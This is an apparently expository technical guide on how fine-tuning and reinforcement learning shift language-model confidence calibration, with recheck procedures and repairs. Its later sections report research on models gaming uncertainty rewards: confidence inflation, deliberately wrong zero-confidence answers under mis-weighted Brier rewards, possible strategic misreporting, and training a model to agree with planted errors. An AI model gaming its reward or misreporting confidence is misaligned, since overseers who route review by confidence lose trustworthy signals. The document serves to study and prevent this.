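Routing can also amplify the stronger judge's errors. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that a judge's biases may cancel out over a typical set of comparisons but not over those a selection rule picks. If a judge slightly favours long answers in some subjects and short ones in others, a router that mostly sends it comparisons from the first group of subjects will introduce a preference for length into training. A developer should therefore have people check a sample of the comparisons the router sends, because the judge's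 average accuracy on a benchmark may not apply to them.

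## Rechecking calibration after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's accuracy, its confidence or both. If a developer keeps the old review threshold, a different share of answers, and a different share of errors, may pass without review. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers often makes a model overconfident, and fine-tuning on a small dataset can leave it almost certain of every answer. Other training runs have left calibration unchanged or improved it. The evidence is too mixed for a developer to skip rechecking calibration after any kind of training.

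### A threshold that changes its meaning

Suppose a developer wants at least 92% of accepted answers to be right. On 1,000 held-out questions, a confidence threshold of 0.9 accepts 500 answers, and 460 of them (92%) are right. After fine-tuning, the same threshold accepts 700 answers, and 567 of them (81%) are right. The model's overall accuracy on the 1,000 questions is 68.7% both before and after fine-tuning, but its confidence has changed. The number of wrong answers that escape review has risen from 40 to 133. The review queue has shrunk from 500 answers to 300, which the developer could easily mistake for an improvement.

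Labelling the new answers shows where the threshold should go:

| Confidence after fine-tuning | Answers | Right | Accuracy of all answers in this band or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1 | 250 | 240 | 240/250 = 96% |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 150 | 128 | 368/400 = 92% |
| 0.95 to 0.98 | 150 | 109 | 477/550 = 87% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 150 | 90 | 567/700 = 81% |
| Below 0.90 | 300 | 120 | 687/1,000 = 69% |

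A threshold of 0.98 restores 92% accuracy among accepted answers. It accepts 400 answers, of which 32 are wrong, and sends 600 to reviewers, 100 more than before fine-tuning. The extra reviews are needed because fine-tuning weakened the model's discrimination, which changing the threshold cannot fix. The 92% has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. It is probably also slightly optimistic, because the developer used the same labels to pick the threshold and measure accuracy. A second held-out set would give a fairer estimate.

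### Training on human feedback

The best-known evidence is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which compared calibration before and after RLHF. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites that report for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. Base models, which have had only pretraining, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks.

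Developers have published little of this kind since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. A company that buys access to a model therefore has to test calibration itself whenever the supplier releases a new version, even if the company does no fine-tuning.

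Preference training is part of the problem because it narrows a model's range of outputs. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), entropy fell steadily while a model trained against a preference reward model. Lower entropy generally means higher token probabilities, and this extra confidence is justified only if accuracy rises to match.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to recheck calibration after reinforcement learning. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimize cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match real frequencies. The theory predicts that models trained this way will often be calibrated over the meanings of their answers, on questions like those in the training data. It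 doesn't rule out such calibration after RLHF or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but it gives no reason to expect it.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) tested the base and RLHF-trained chat versions of Llama 2 on reworded questions. Combining answers to several rewordings barely improved the base model's calibration, which suggests that its confidence on a single wording was already well calibrated. The paper concludes that later training may make a model overfit to particular wordings.

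Calibration error after preference alignment varies widely between models. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured four open models that it classes as preference-aligned. On multiple-choice questions, their ECE ranged from 0.058 for Vicuna-7B to 0.335 for Mistral-7B. A developer could almost ignore an error of 0.058, but an error of 0.335 would make most thresholds meaningless. Both figures describe the models after alignment, so they don't show how much of the error alignment caused.

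### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. Besides ECE, they report positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy:

PCE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × (average confidence in bin *b* − accuracy in bin *b*), for overconfident bins only.

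The reason for a second measure is that ECE can fall simply because accuracy rises. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Signal | Training | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
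| | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

With token probability as the signal, PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper's text reports these figures as AIME 2024 results, but its results table lists them as five-benchmark averages and gives 0.431 and 0.505 for AIME 2024. With stated confidence as the signal, both calibration errors fell. Discrimination worsened for both signals, and stated confidence ended up little better than chance.

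How much overconfidence rose is uncertain. Under the formula, PCE can never exceed ECE, but it does in the second row, so the calculation must have differed from the formula. Ma and colleagues also report that average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. With an accuracy of 42.5%, confidence that high would put ECE at 0.55 or more, but they report 0.37. If the confidence figures are right, a threshold of 0.9 that divided the answers roughly in half before training would accept nearly all of them afterward.

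Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, offer a theoretical account of the loss of discrimination. They start from GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Its updates are equivalent to taking every pair of one right and one wrong answer to a question and widening the gap

*t* = average log-probability per token of the right answer − the same average for the wrong answer.

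GRPO's objective gives equal credit for equal increases in *t*, the right answer's confidence minus the wrong answer's. AUROC depends only on whether *t* is positive for each pair. If an update changes *t* from 1 to 3 for one pair and from 0.5 to −0.5 for another, the total grows from 1.5 to 2.5, which counts as progress under GRPO. But AUROC drops from 1 to 0.5, because the wrong answer in the second pair now has the higher confidence.

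The proof shows only that GRPO's objective doesn't guarantee better discrimination, not that discrimination must get worse. In the experiments, discrimination did get worse as accuracy improved. After GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an AUROC of 0.54 on AIME 2025 when comparing answers to the same question. Wang and colleagues suggest that GRPO overfits easy problems and makes both right and wrong answers more probable.

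GRPO can also make a model poorly calibrated when outcomes are partly random. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether altering a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result. GRPO produced an ECE of 0.292. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, ECE was 0.036 and accuracy was almost the same.

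A small example shows why the division matters. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model samples two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9. If the event happens, the prediction of 0.9 earns 0.25 more than the other. If it doesn't, 0.9 earns 1.10 less. On average, 0.9 earns

0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10 = −0.15

relative to 0.7, so the reward favours the correct probability. But dividing by the standard deviation of a group of two turns every advantage into +1 or −1, whatever the size of the difference. The prediction of 0.9 then has an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training makes it more common.

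Reinforcement learning itself doesn't cause the miscalibration. Bereket and Leskovec also tested PPO, which trains a second model to predict the reward, and RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others. PPO had an ECE of 0.038 and RLOO had one of 0.040. In a simulation with known probabilities, PPO, RLOO and GRPO without the division all had an ECE of 0.005 or less. Developers who train a model to forecast should therefore remove the division. Removing it won't solve the problem for ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, because discrimination still declined when Wang and colleagues used GRPO without it.

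Some reinforcement learning methods have improved calibration directly. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that ranks a model's answers by token-level confidence and trains on the ranking. The method improved calibration without reducing accuracy on arithmetic and multiple-choice tasks, and models that were poorly calibrated at the start improved substantially in both calibration and accuracy. It may not help every model, since He and colleagues reported mixed results for similar rewards.

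### Supervised and instruction tuning

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, compared base models with fine-tuned versions on sentence completion, mathematics, coding and story writing. They added up the next-token entropy at every step until the model stopped, which measures uncertainty about the content and length of an output. Fine-tuning generally lowered this total, by amounts that varied greatly between tasks. An entropy threshold set before fine-tuning would therefore tend to flag fewer outputs afterwards, and it might need a different correction for code than for stories.

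The entropy that remained after fine-tuning was more closely related to meaning. The correlation between entropy per token and the variety of meanings among a model's outputs nearly tripled, controlling for length, task and model family. Entropy could therefore be a better signal after fine-tuning, since less of it comes from wording, but variety of meaning doesn't necessarily mean error.

Overconfidence can be severe when the training set is small. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, called an adapter, and leaves the original parameters fixed. On a small version of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, the model was right 68% of the time and had an ECE of 30.8%. If all the calibration error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 99%. ECE was 24.9% on a medium-sized version of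 WinoGrande and only 7.4% on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ.

These results are consistent with the theory that cross-entropy training favours calibration. The loss rewards accurate probabilities on new examples, but a model that has memorized its training examples can keep lowering its loss on them by pushing the probabilities of their answers towards 100%. It is then similarly certain about its answers to questions it hasn't seen.

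Light fine-tuning may not worsen calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B for one pass on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions about school subjects and moral scenarios, ECE was 0.097 before training and 0.099 afterward. Accuracy fell from 55.6% to 53.9%.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with mistakes

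The trivia run was a control for an experiment on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Sahoo trained another copy of Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 750 steps on prompts that contained a planted wrong answer. The reward was +1 for agreeing with the wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty.

| Model | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
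|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 | 55.6% |
| Trivia with correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 | 53.9% |
| Reward for agreeing with wrong answers | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 | 54.9% |

ECE rose by 0.006 compared with the original model. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.38), meaning that random variation alone would produce a gap at least this large about 38% of the time. The experiment didn't show a collapse, although the paper's title uses the word. Sahoo reports the lack of significance and uses "collapse" to mean a state the trend might lead to.

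The result doesn't prove that such training is harmless either. The intervals are wide enough to include a rise of 0.02 or more. Before training, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, so the new reward had to overcome an existing tendency to correct it. Part of the reward was also for confident wording, but Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities of the four answer options. That measurement could have missed a change in how the model expresses certainty, which a review system that uses stated confidence would depend on.

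### Rescaling the confidence

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each option and converts the logits to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit *zᵢ* by a constant *T* first:

probability of option *i* = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ e^(*zⱼ*/*T*).

A *T* above 1 lowers the confidence in the top option without changing which option is on top, so accuracy stays the same. The developer chooses the *T* that minimizes cross-entropy on labelled held-out data.

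The equivalent for a single confidence score is to divide its log-odds, ln(confidence / (1 − confidence)), by *T*. In the opening example, *T* = 1.77 turns 0.98 into 0.90, so the old threshold of 0.9 on the rescaled scores accepts the same 400 answers as a threshold of 0.98 on the original scores. The *T* that minimizes cross-entropy may differ from 1.77 because it has to fit the whole range of confidence, so the developer should still check the accuracy of accepted answers after rescaling.

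The labelled data have to resemble the questions that the model will face. Jin and colleagues fitted temperatures on multiple-choice exam questions and, separately, on Alpaca, a set of general questions and instructions, then tested both on exam questions. They also tested CALM, a training method of their own that uses Alpaca. The table shows ECE, followed by accuracy:

| Model | No repair | Temperature from exam questions | Temperature from Alpaca | CALM from Alpaca | Accuracy before CALM | Accuracy after CALM |
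|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 59.8% | 51.6% |

A temperature fitted on similar questions gave the lowest error for every model. A temperature fitted on Alpaca gave two of the four models a higher error than leaving them uncorrected.

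Matrix scaling is more flexible. For a question with four options, it multiplies the logarithms of the four probabilities by a 4 × 4 matrix, adds a constant for each option and converts the results back to probabilities. The matrix and constants contain 20 adjustable numbers, which can correct a bias such as choosing option A too often, so matrix scaling can change the model's answer as well as its confidence.

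Sahoo fitted matrix scaling on 200 questions and tested it on another 800. ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.042 for the model trained to agree with mistakes, and from 0.101 to 0.060 for the original model. Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 3 percentage points across the three models. The trivia-trained model reached 0.037, and Sahoo interprets the remaining gap as lasting damage from the sycophantic reward. The evidence for that damage is weak, because the original model kept a larger error than either fine-tuned model. Matrix scaling needs a fixed list of options, so it can't be used for free-form answers.

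### Training for calibration

A developer who can't collect labels for every use might try to train the model to be better calibrated in general. CALM does this by alternating between fitting the model to correct answers and adjusting temperature-like numbers, one pair for each token in the vocabulary, to raise the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out inputs. The idea is that models are usually overconfident, so spreading out the probabilities should help.

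CALM reduced ECE on all four models without using exam questions, but the loss in accuracy ranged from none on Vicuna to 8.2 percentage points on Mistral. Llama's average on five general benchmarks also fell by 5.8 points. Results for Llama and Mistral varied noticeably between training runs. On this evidence, temperature scaling works better and takes less compute when questions of the right kind are available.

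For reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues propose Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), which replaces GRPO's equal credit for every increase in the gap *t* with the loss

ln(1 + e^(−*t*/*τ*)),

where *τ* controls how quickly the benefit of a wider gap fades. In the earlier example, the gaps went from 1 and 0.5 to 3 and −0.5. With *τ* = 0.5, the total loss rises from 0.44 to 1.32, so CAPO would discourage the update that GRPO counts as progress.

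CAPO also filters out right answers to which the original model assigns very low probability, since they may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers to which it assigns very high probability, since they may be nearly right. Without this filter, accuracy stalled or declined. On AIME 2025, the 7B model's AUROC was 0.79 with CAPO, compared with 0.54 with GRPO. CAPO's accuracy matched or exceeded GRPO's across the mathematics benchmarks. CAPO improves discrimination between right and wrong answers, but token probabilities still don't equal the chance of being right, so a CAPO-trained model needs a new threshold like any other fine-tuned model.

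Ma and colleagues take a different approach, separating the training of answers from the training of confidence. They argue that the two goals conflict in an overconfident model. If confidence and correctness tend to rise together, an update that raises accuracy also raises confidence, while better calibration requires lower confidence. Their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), has the model write its answer first and its confidence after it. The reward for correctness changes only how the model produces the answer, and a separate reward changes only how it produces the confidence. The second reward is higher the closer the stated confidence is to

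target = *λ* × share of the group's answers that are right + (1 − *λ*) × (1 if this answer is right, 0 if it is wrong).

If two of eight answers are right and *λ* = 0.5, the target is 0.625 for each right answer and 0.125 for each wrong one. Averaged over the five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128. RLCR, which adds a calibration penalty to the ordinary reward, had a similar ECE of 0.139 but only 56.5% accuracy. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy dropped to 57.3% and ECE roughly doubled to 0.258.

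However, DCPO's reward doesn't guarantee calibration. It penalizes the absolute distance from the target, so a model does best by stating the median of the possible targets, not their mean. In the example, a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best by stating 0.125, although its chance of being right is 0.25. If six of the eight answers were right, it would do best by stating 0.875, although its chance of being right would be 0.75. So a threshold for a DCPO-trained model still needs to be checked against labels.

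### Bayesian adapters

Ordinary LoRA learns one value for each adapter parameter, while a Bayesian version learns a range of plausible values, samples several adapters from that range and averages their predictions. Where the training data leave the answer uncertain, their predictions differ and the average is less confident. This works like an ensemble but doesn't require training several full models.

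On the small WinoGrande set, Lin and colleagues' method reduced ECE from 30.8% to 4.9%, while temperature scaling reduced it to 12.8%. Their method also raised accuracy from 68.0% to 70.9%. Temperature scaling did better on two of the six datasets, including ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, where its ECE was 4.6%, compared with 9.2% for their method. The Bayesian adapter took about 23% longer to train than ordinary LoRA and, with four samples, 2.8 times as long to answer.

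Its advantage was often larger on unfamiliar subjects. Lin and colleagues trained on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested on four more distant subjects:

| Subject | ECE, ordinary LoRA | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Bayesian adapter | Accuracy, ordinary LoRA | Accuracy, Bayesian adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 34.2% | 16.4% | 11.1% | 42.0% | 46.3% |
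| Engineering | 38.4% | 16.1% | 20.4% | 41.2% | 37.5% |
| Law | 35.2% | 22.7% | 16.5% | 37.4% | 37.9% |
| Health | 34.2% | 17.4% | 12.9% | 48.3% | 50.6% |

Engineering was the exception, where accuracy fell by 3.7 points and ECE was higher than with temperature scaling. Even the lowest ECEs in the table are too high for a threshold set on elementary science to be reused for these subjects.

*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a lighter version called DALorRA. A LoRA adapter is a sum of a few simple components, and DALorRA learns a probability of switching each one on. It then averages predictions over ten random combinations. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut ECE on the small WinoGrande set from 17.0% to 7.8%, while accuracy fell from 77.9% to 77.4%. Across six datasets, accuracy rose or fell by no more than 0.7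 points. Training was faster than with ordinary LoRA, but evaluation took six to eight times as long in the timing tests.

### A recheck procedure

1. **Save a baseline before training.** Run the model on held-out questions from the intended use. Keep its answers and confidence scores, the share of answers above the threshold, and the accuracy of those answers. Use the settings from the acceptance test, both now and after training.

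2. **Compare confidence before labelling anything.** Run the fine-tuned model on the same questions and count the answers above the old threshold. A jump from 50% to 70%, as in the opening example, is reason enough to suspend automatic acceptance. An unchanged share proves little, because accuracy can change while confidence stays the same.

3. **Label the new answers.** Old labels remain valid only where the answer is the same. Start with answers above the threshold, since errors there would escape. A few hundred accepted answers will reveal a fall in accuracy from 92% to 81%, but reliably detecting a fall from 92% to 90% takes about 3,200 in each test.

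4. **Compare AUROC with the baseline, subject by subject.** If it has held up, move the threshold or fit a new temperature. If it has fallen sharply, look for another signal or change the training method, because rescaling a single confidence score leaves the ranking of answers as it was.

5. **Fit the correction on the right data.** Use labels from the subject in which the threshold will apply, and confirm the result on fresh answers.

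6. **Repeat the test after every round of training and every new version from a supplier.** If confidence also decides how strongly examples change the model, finish the test before the next round begins.

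## Preventing a model from gaming its uncertainty signal

Ordinary fine-tuning can shift a model's confidence as a side effect. The risk is greater when confidence affects what the model earns in training, because the reward can then rise without the answers getting any better. People use "gaming" for at least three different problems, and the evidence for them is far from equal:

| Problem | What happens | Evidence |
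|---|---|---|
| Confidence inflation | Training rewards confidence, so confidence rises whether or not accuracy does | Strong: several research groups have observed it, mostly in small models on mathematics |
| Confidence reward hacking | The reward pays more for a wrong answer with low confidence than for an honest attempt | Good: a proof that the incentive exists, and experiments in which some models followed it |
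| Strategic misreporting | A model with information about what its confidence triggers reports a false value to get a better outcome | Weak: mainly a theoretical argument |

### Rewarding a model for being confident

Correct answers are expensive to collect, so some researchers have used a model's own confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, call their version Intuitor. It runs GRPO but replaces the verifier's score with self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal:

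self-certainty = average over the answer's tokens of −(1/*V*) Σ ln(*V* × *p_v*),

where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *p_v* is the probability of token *v*. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, equal probabilities give 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The result is the same whether the favoured token is right or wrong.

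The first results were encouraging. Training Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor on 7,500 mathematics problems without their answers raised its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 54.4% to 61.2%. GRPO with the correct answers reached 63.6%. On a coding benchmark, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 8.5%.

Zhao and colleagues also compared two ways of computing the reward. When a fixed copy of the original model scored the answers, the model being trained learned around step 100 to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its self-certainty score, but its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. When the current version of the model did the scoring, training remained stable. Zhao and colleagues concluded that updating the scorer prevents this exploitation.

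Later runs contradict that conclusion. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with the Intuitor reward and an updating scorer:

| | Step 30 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 55.03 | 61.54 |
| Next-token entropy | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Accuracy on MATH | 73.43% | 0% |

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also fell to zero while its self-certainty rose. The two papers used different models and settings, so it is unclear what kept the earlier run stable. In another comparison in the later paper, Intuitor lost only 7 percentage points between its peak and the end of training.

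On one problem, the Intuitor model's answer became more confident but less accurate with further training. The problem asks for the sum of the proper divisors of 284 (those smaller than 284), then for the sum of the result's proper divisors. At its best checkpoint, the model solved it with an average self-certainty of 93.74. At the end of training, the model calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 off its list of divisors. It checked the list repeatedly without finding the mistake, and its self-certainty had risen to 101.60.

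### Why confidence rewards eventually fail

When the reward is confidence, GRPO also reinforces confident wrong answers. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

He and colleagues, whose work on rewards without labels came up earlier, show how this compounds when the reward is agreement with the majority answer. If each round of training reached its optimum, with a KL coefficient of *β*, the probability *p* of the majority answer would become

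new *p* = *p* × e^(1/*β*) / (*p* × e^(1/*β*) + 1 − *p*).

With *β* = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and then 93% in three rounds. Real training moves the probability only part of that distance each round, but in the same direction. The formula has no term for correctness. When He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, its preferred answer switched from right to wrong, or wrong to right, on only three. On the other 22, training strengthened the preference the model already had.

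They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems with five different rewards and found that the type of failure depended on the reward:

| Reward | What happened in training | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty, or agreement with the majority | Slow decline | These rewards push less directly on the probabilities of individual tokens |
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became very short | Every extra token lowers the product |
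| Low entropy, averaged over tokens (two versions) | Answers became repetitive | Repeated text is easy to predict and lowers the average |

Averaging entropy over tokens removes the penalty on length, but it lets a model lower its measured uncertainty by padding its answers. Adding 100 perfectly predictable tokens to a 100-token answer halves its average entropy.

Tuning delayed these failures but did not prevent them. Even with the most stable settings that He and colleagues found, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Very small training sets were safer, so confidence rewards suit brief adaptation to a particular set of problems better than long training.

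Other comparisons show the same general pattern. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested self-certainty and two entropy rewards. Most base models improved for about 20 steps and then declined, and the early gains came mainly from following instructions better. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little, while Qwen2.5-Math kept improving throughout. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that self-certainty rewards led to collapse in every setting tested. Rewarding agreement with the majority answer helped only models with extra mathematical pretraining. Ordinary training usually tolerated wrong labels on 30% of the problems, so an imperfect check from outside the model was safer than the model's own confidence.

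Lu and colleagues tried to fix the Intuitor reward. Accuracy at the end of training was only 15.1% when they randomly discarded 40% of the answers before each update, and 6.1% when they gave a reward of 1 to the two most confident answers in each group and 0 to the rest. Their method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), did much better. It sorts each answer's tokens by self-certainty, divides them into ten bands from most to least certain, and compares answers band by band. An answer beats another if its average self-certainty is higher in at least eight bands, and it earns a reward if it beats at least three-quarters of the others.

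In one comparison, SIF reached 73.4% accuracy and ended at 72.7%. But that training run on the MATH dataset lasted only 115 steps, and the most stable settings in the experiments by He and colleagues went about 1,000 steps without collapsing, so SIF may have only delayed the collapse.

### Why scoring only correctness favours guessing

A developer who has correct answers can reward correctness instead of confidence, but rewarding correctness alone doesn't encourage a model to report uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare this to an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is always the better strategy.

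Their later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

The usual remedy is a penalty for errors. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs *L* and declining earns 0, a guess with chance *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. Guessing then pays only when

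*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

A penalty of 3 sets this threshold at 75%. Kalai and colleagues recommend putting the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 questions with stated thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The models declined more often at higher thresholds, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores and would have done better by declining every question.

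The same experiment shows how a scoring rule can discourage a useful safeguard. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. The safeguard improved every model's score under the stated penalties.

### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

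Training can go further and reward the confidence number itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers and states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The reward is

reward = correctness − (*c* − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule because stating the true probability earns the best expected score. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one costs 0.81. At a confidence of 0.2, a right answer earns only 0.36, but a wrong one costs just 0.04.

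If an answer has chance *p* of being right and the model states *p*, the average reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table also shows averages over six datasets that played no part in training:

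| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, then a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

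On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lost less than one point of accuracy. On the other datasets, its confidence ranked answers better than the alternatives did, but its ECE of 0.21 is too high for a fixed review threshold. In mathematics, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. RLCR's lower score in the earlier comparison with DCPO shows that the loss of accuracy is not always small.

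Later work builds on the same reward. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning separately from its confidence in the answer.

### When a wrong answer pays more

RLCR gives the Brier score the same weight as correctness. If a developer doubles the Brier score's weight to emphasize calibration, the model can get more reward by deliberately answering wrongly with low confidence than by making an honest attempt. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this behavior confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

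With a weight of *k* on the Brier score, the average reward for an honest attempt is

*p* − *k* × *p*(1 − *p*).

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores exactly 0, because it gets no point for correctness and no Brier penalty. If the penalty has a weight of *k* = 1, an honest attempt with probability *p* of being right scores *p*² on average, which is never below 0. If *k* = 2, it averages *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. At *p* = 0.3, for example, an honest attempt averages 0.09 with *k* = 1 and −0.12 with *k* = 2. In general, a deliberate error scores better when *p* is below 1 − 1/*k*, so *k* = 4 would favor deliberate errors on any question the model has less than a 75% chance of getting right.

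Tan and colleagues tested several rewards on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random. The logarithmic reward in the table adds ln *c* for a right answer and ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one.

| Reward | A deliberate error pays more when *p* is below | Easy questions right | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
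| Correctness + Brier, weight 1 | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + Brier, weight 2 | 0.50 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + logarithmic, weight 1 | 0.65 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With a Brier weight of 2, the model lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. This matches the theory, because an honest attempt at a hard question is more likely to have a negative expected reward. Some of the model's responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. These are less harmful than convincing falsehoods, but the model gave up on many questions it could have answered.

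Calibration measures can't detect this, because a model that answers every question wrongly with zero confidence has a perfect ECE and Brier score. Detecting it also requires measuring accuracy, preferably by difficulty, since an average over mostly easy questions could hide a drop in accuracy on the hard ones.

A faulty reward doesn't always produce this behaviour. With a Brier weight of 2, accuracy hardly changed on the ordinary version of HotpotQA or on BigMath, a set of mathematics problems. But on DeepMath, a harder set, accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty, including on questions where an honest attempt should have been worthwhile. The model may have learned to give up while most questions were still too hard for it, and then made too few real attempts to discover that answering had become worthwhile. Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when hacking occurs.

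### A test for the reward

A developer can check a reward before training. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer at confidence *c* and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove that a smooth reward is safe from confidence reward hacking if and only if it meets these conditions:

- *f* and *g* satisfy *f*′(*c*) / (*c* − 1) = *g*′(*c*) / *c*, where ′ means the rate of change, and this ratio is never positive. This makes honest confidence the best report.
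- At confidence close to zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

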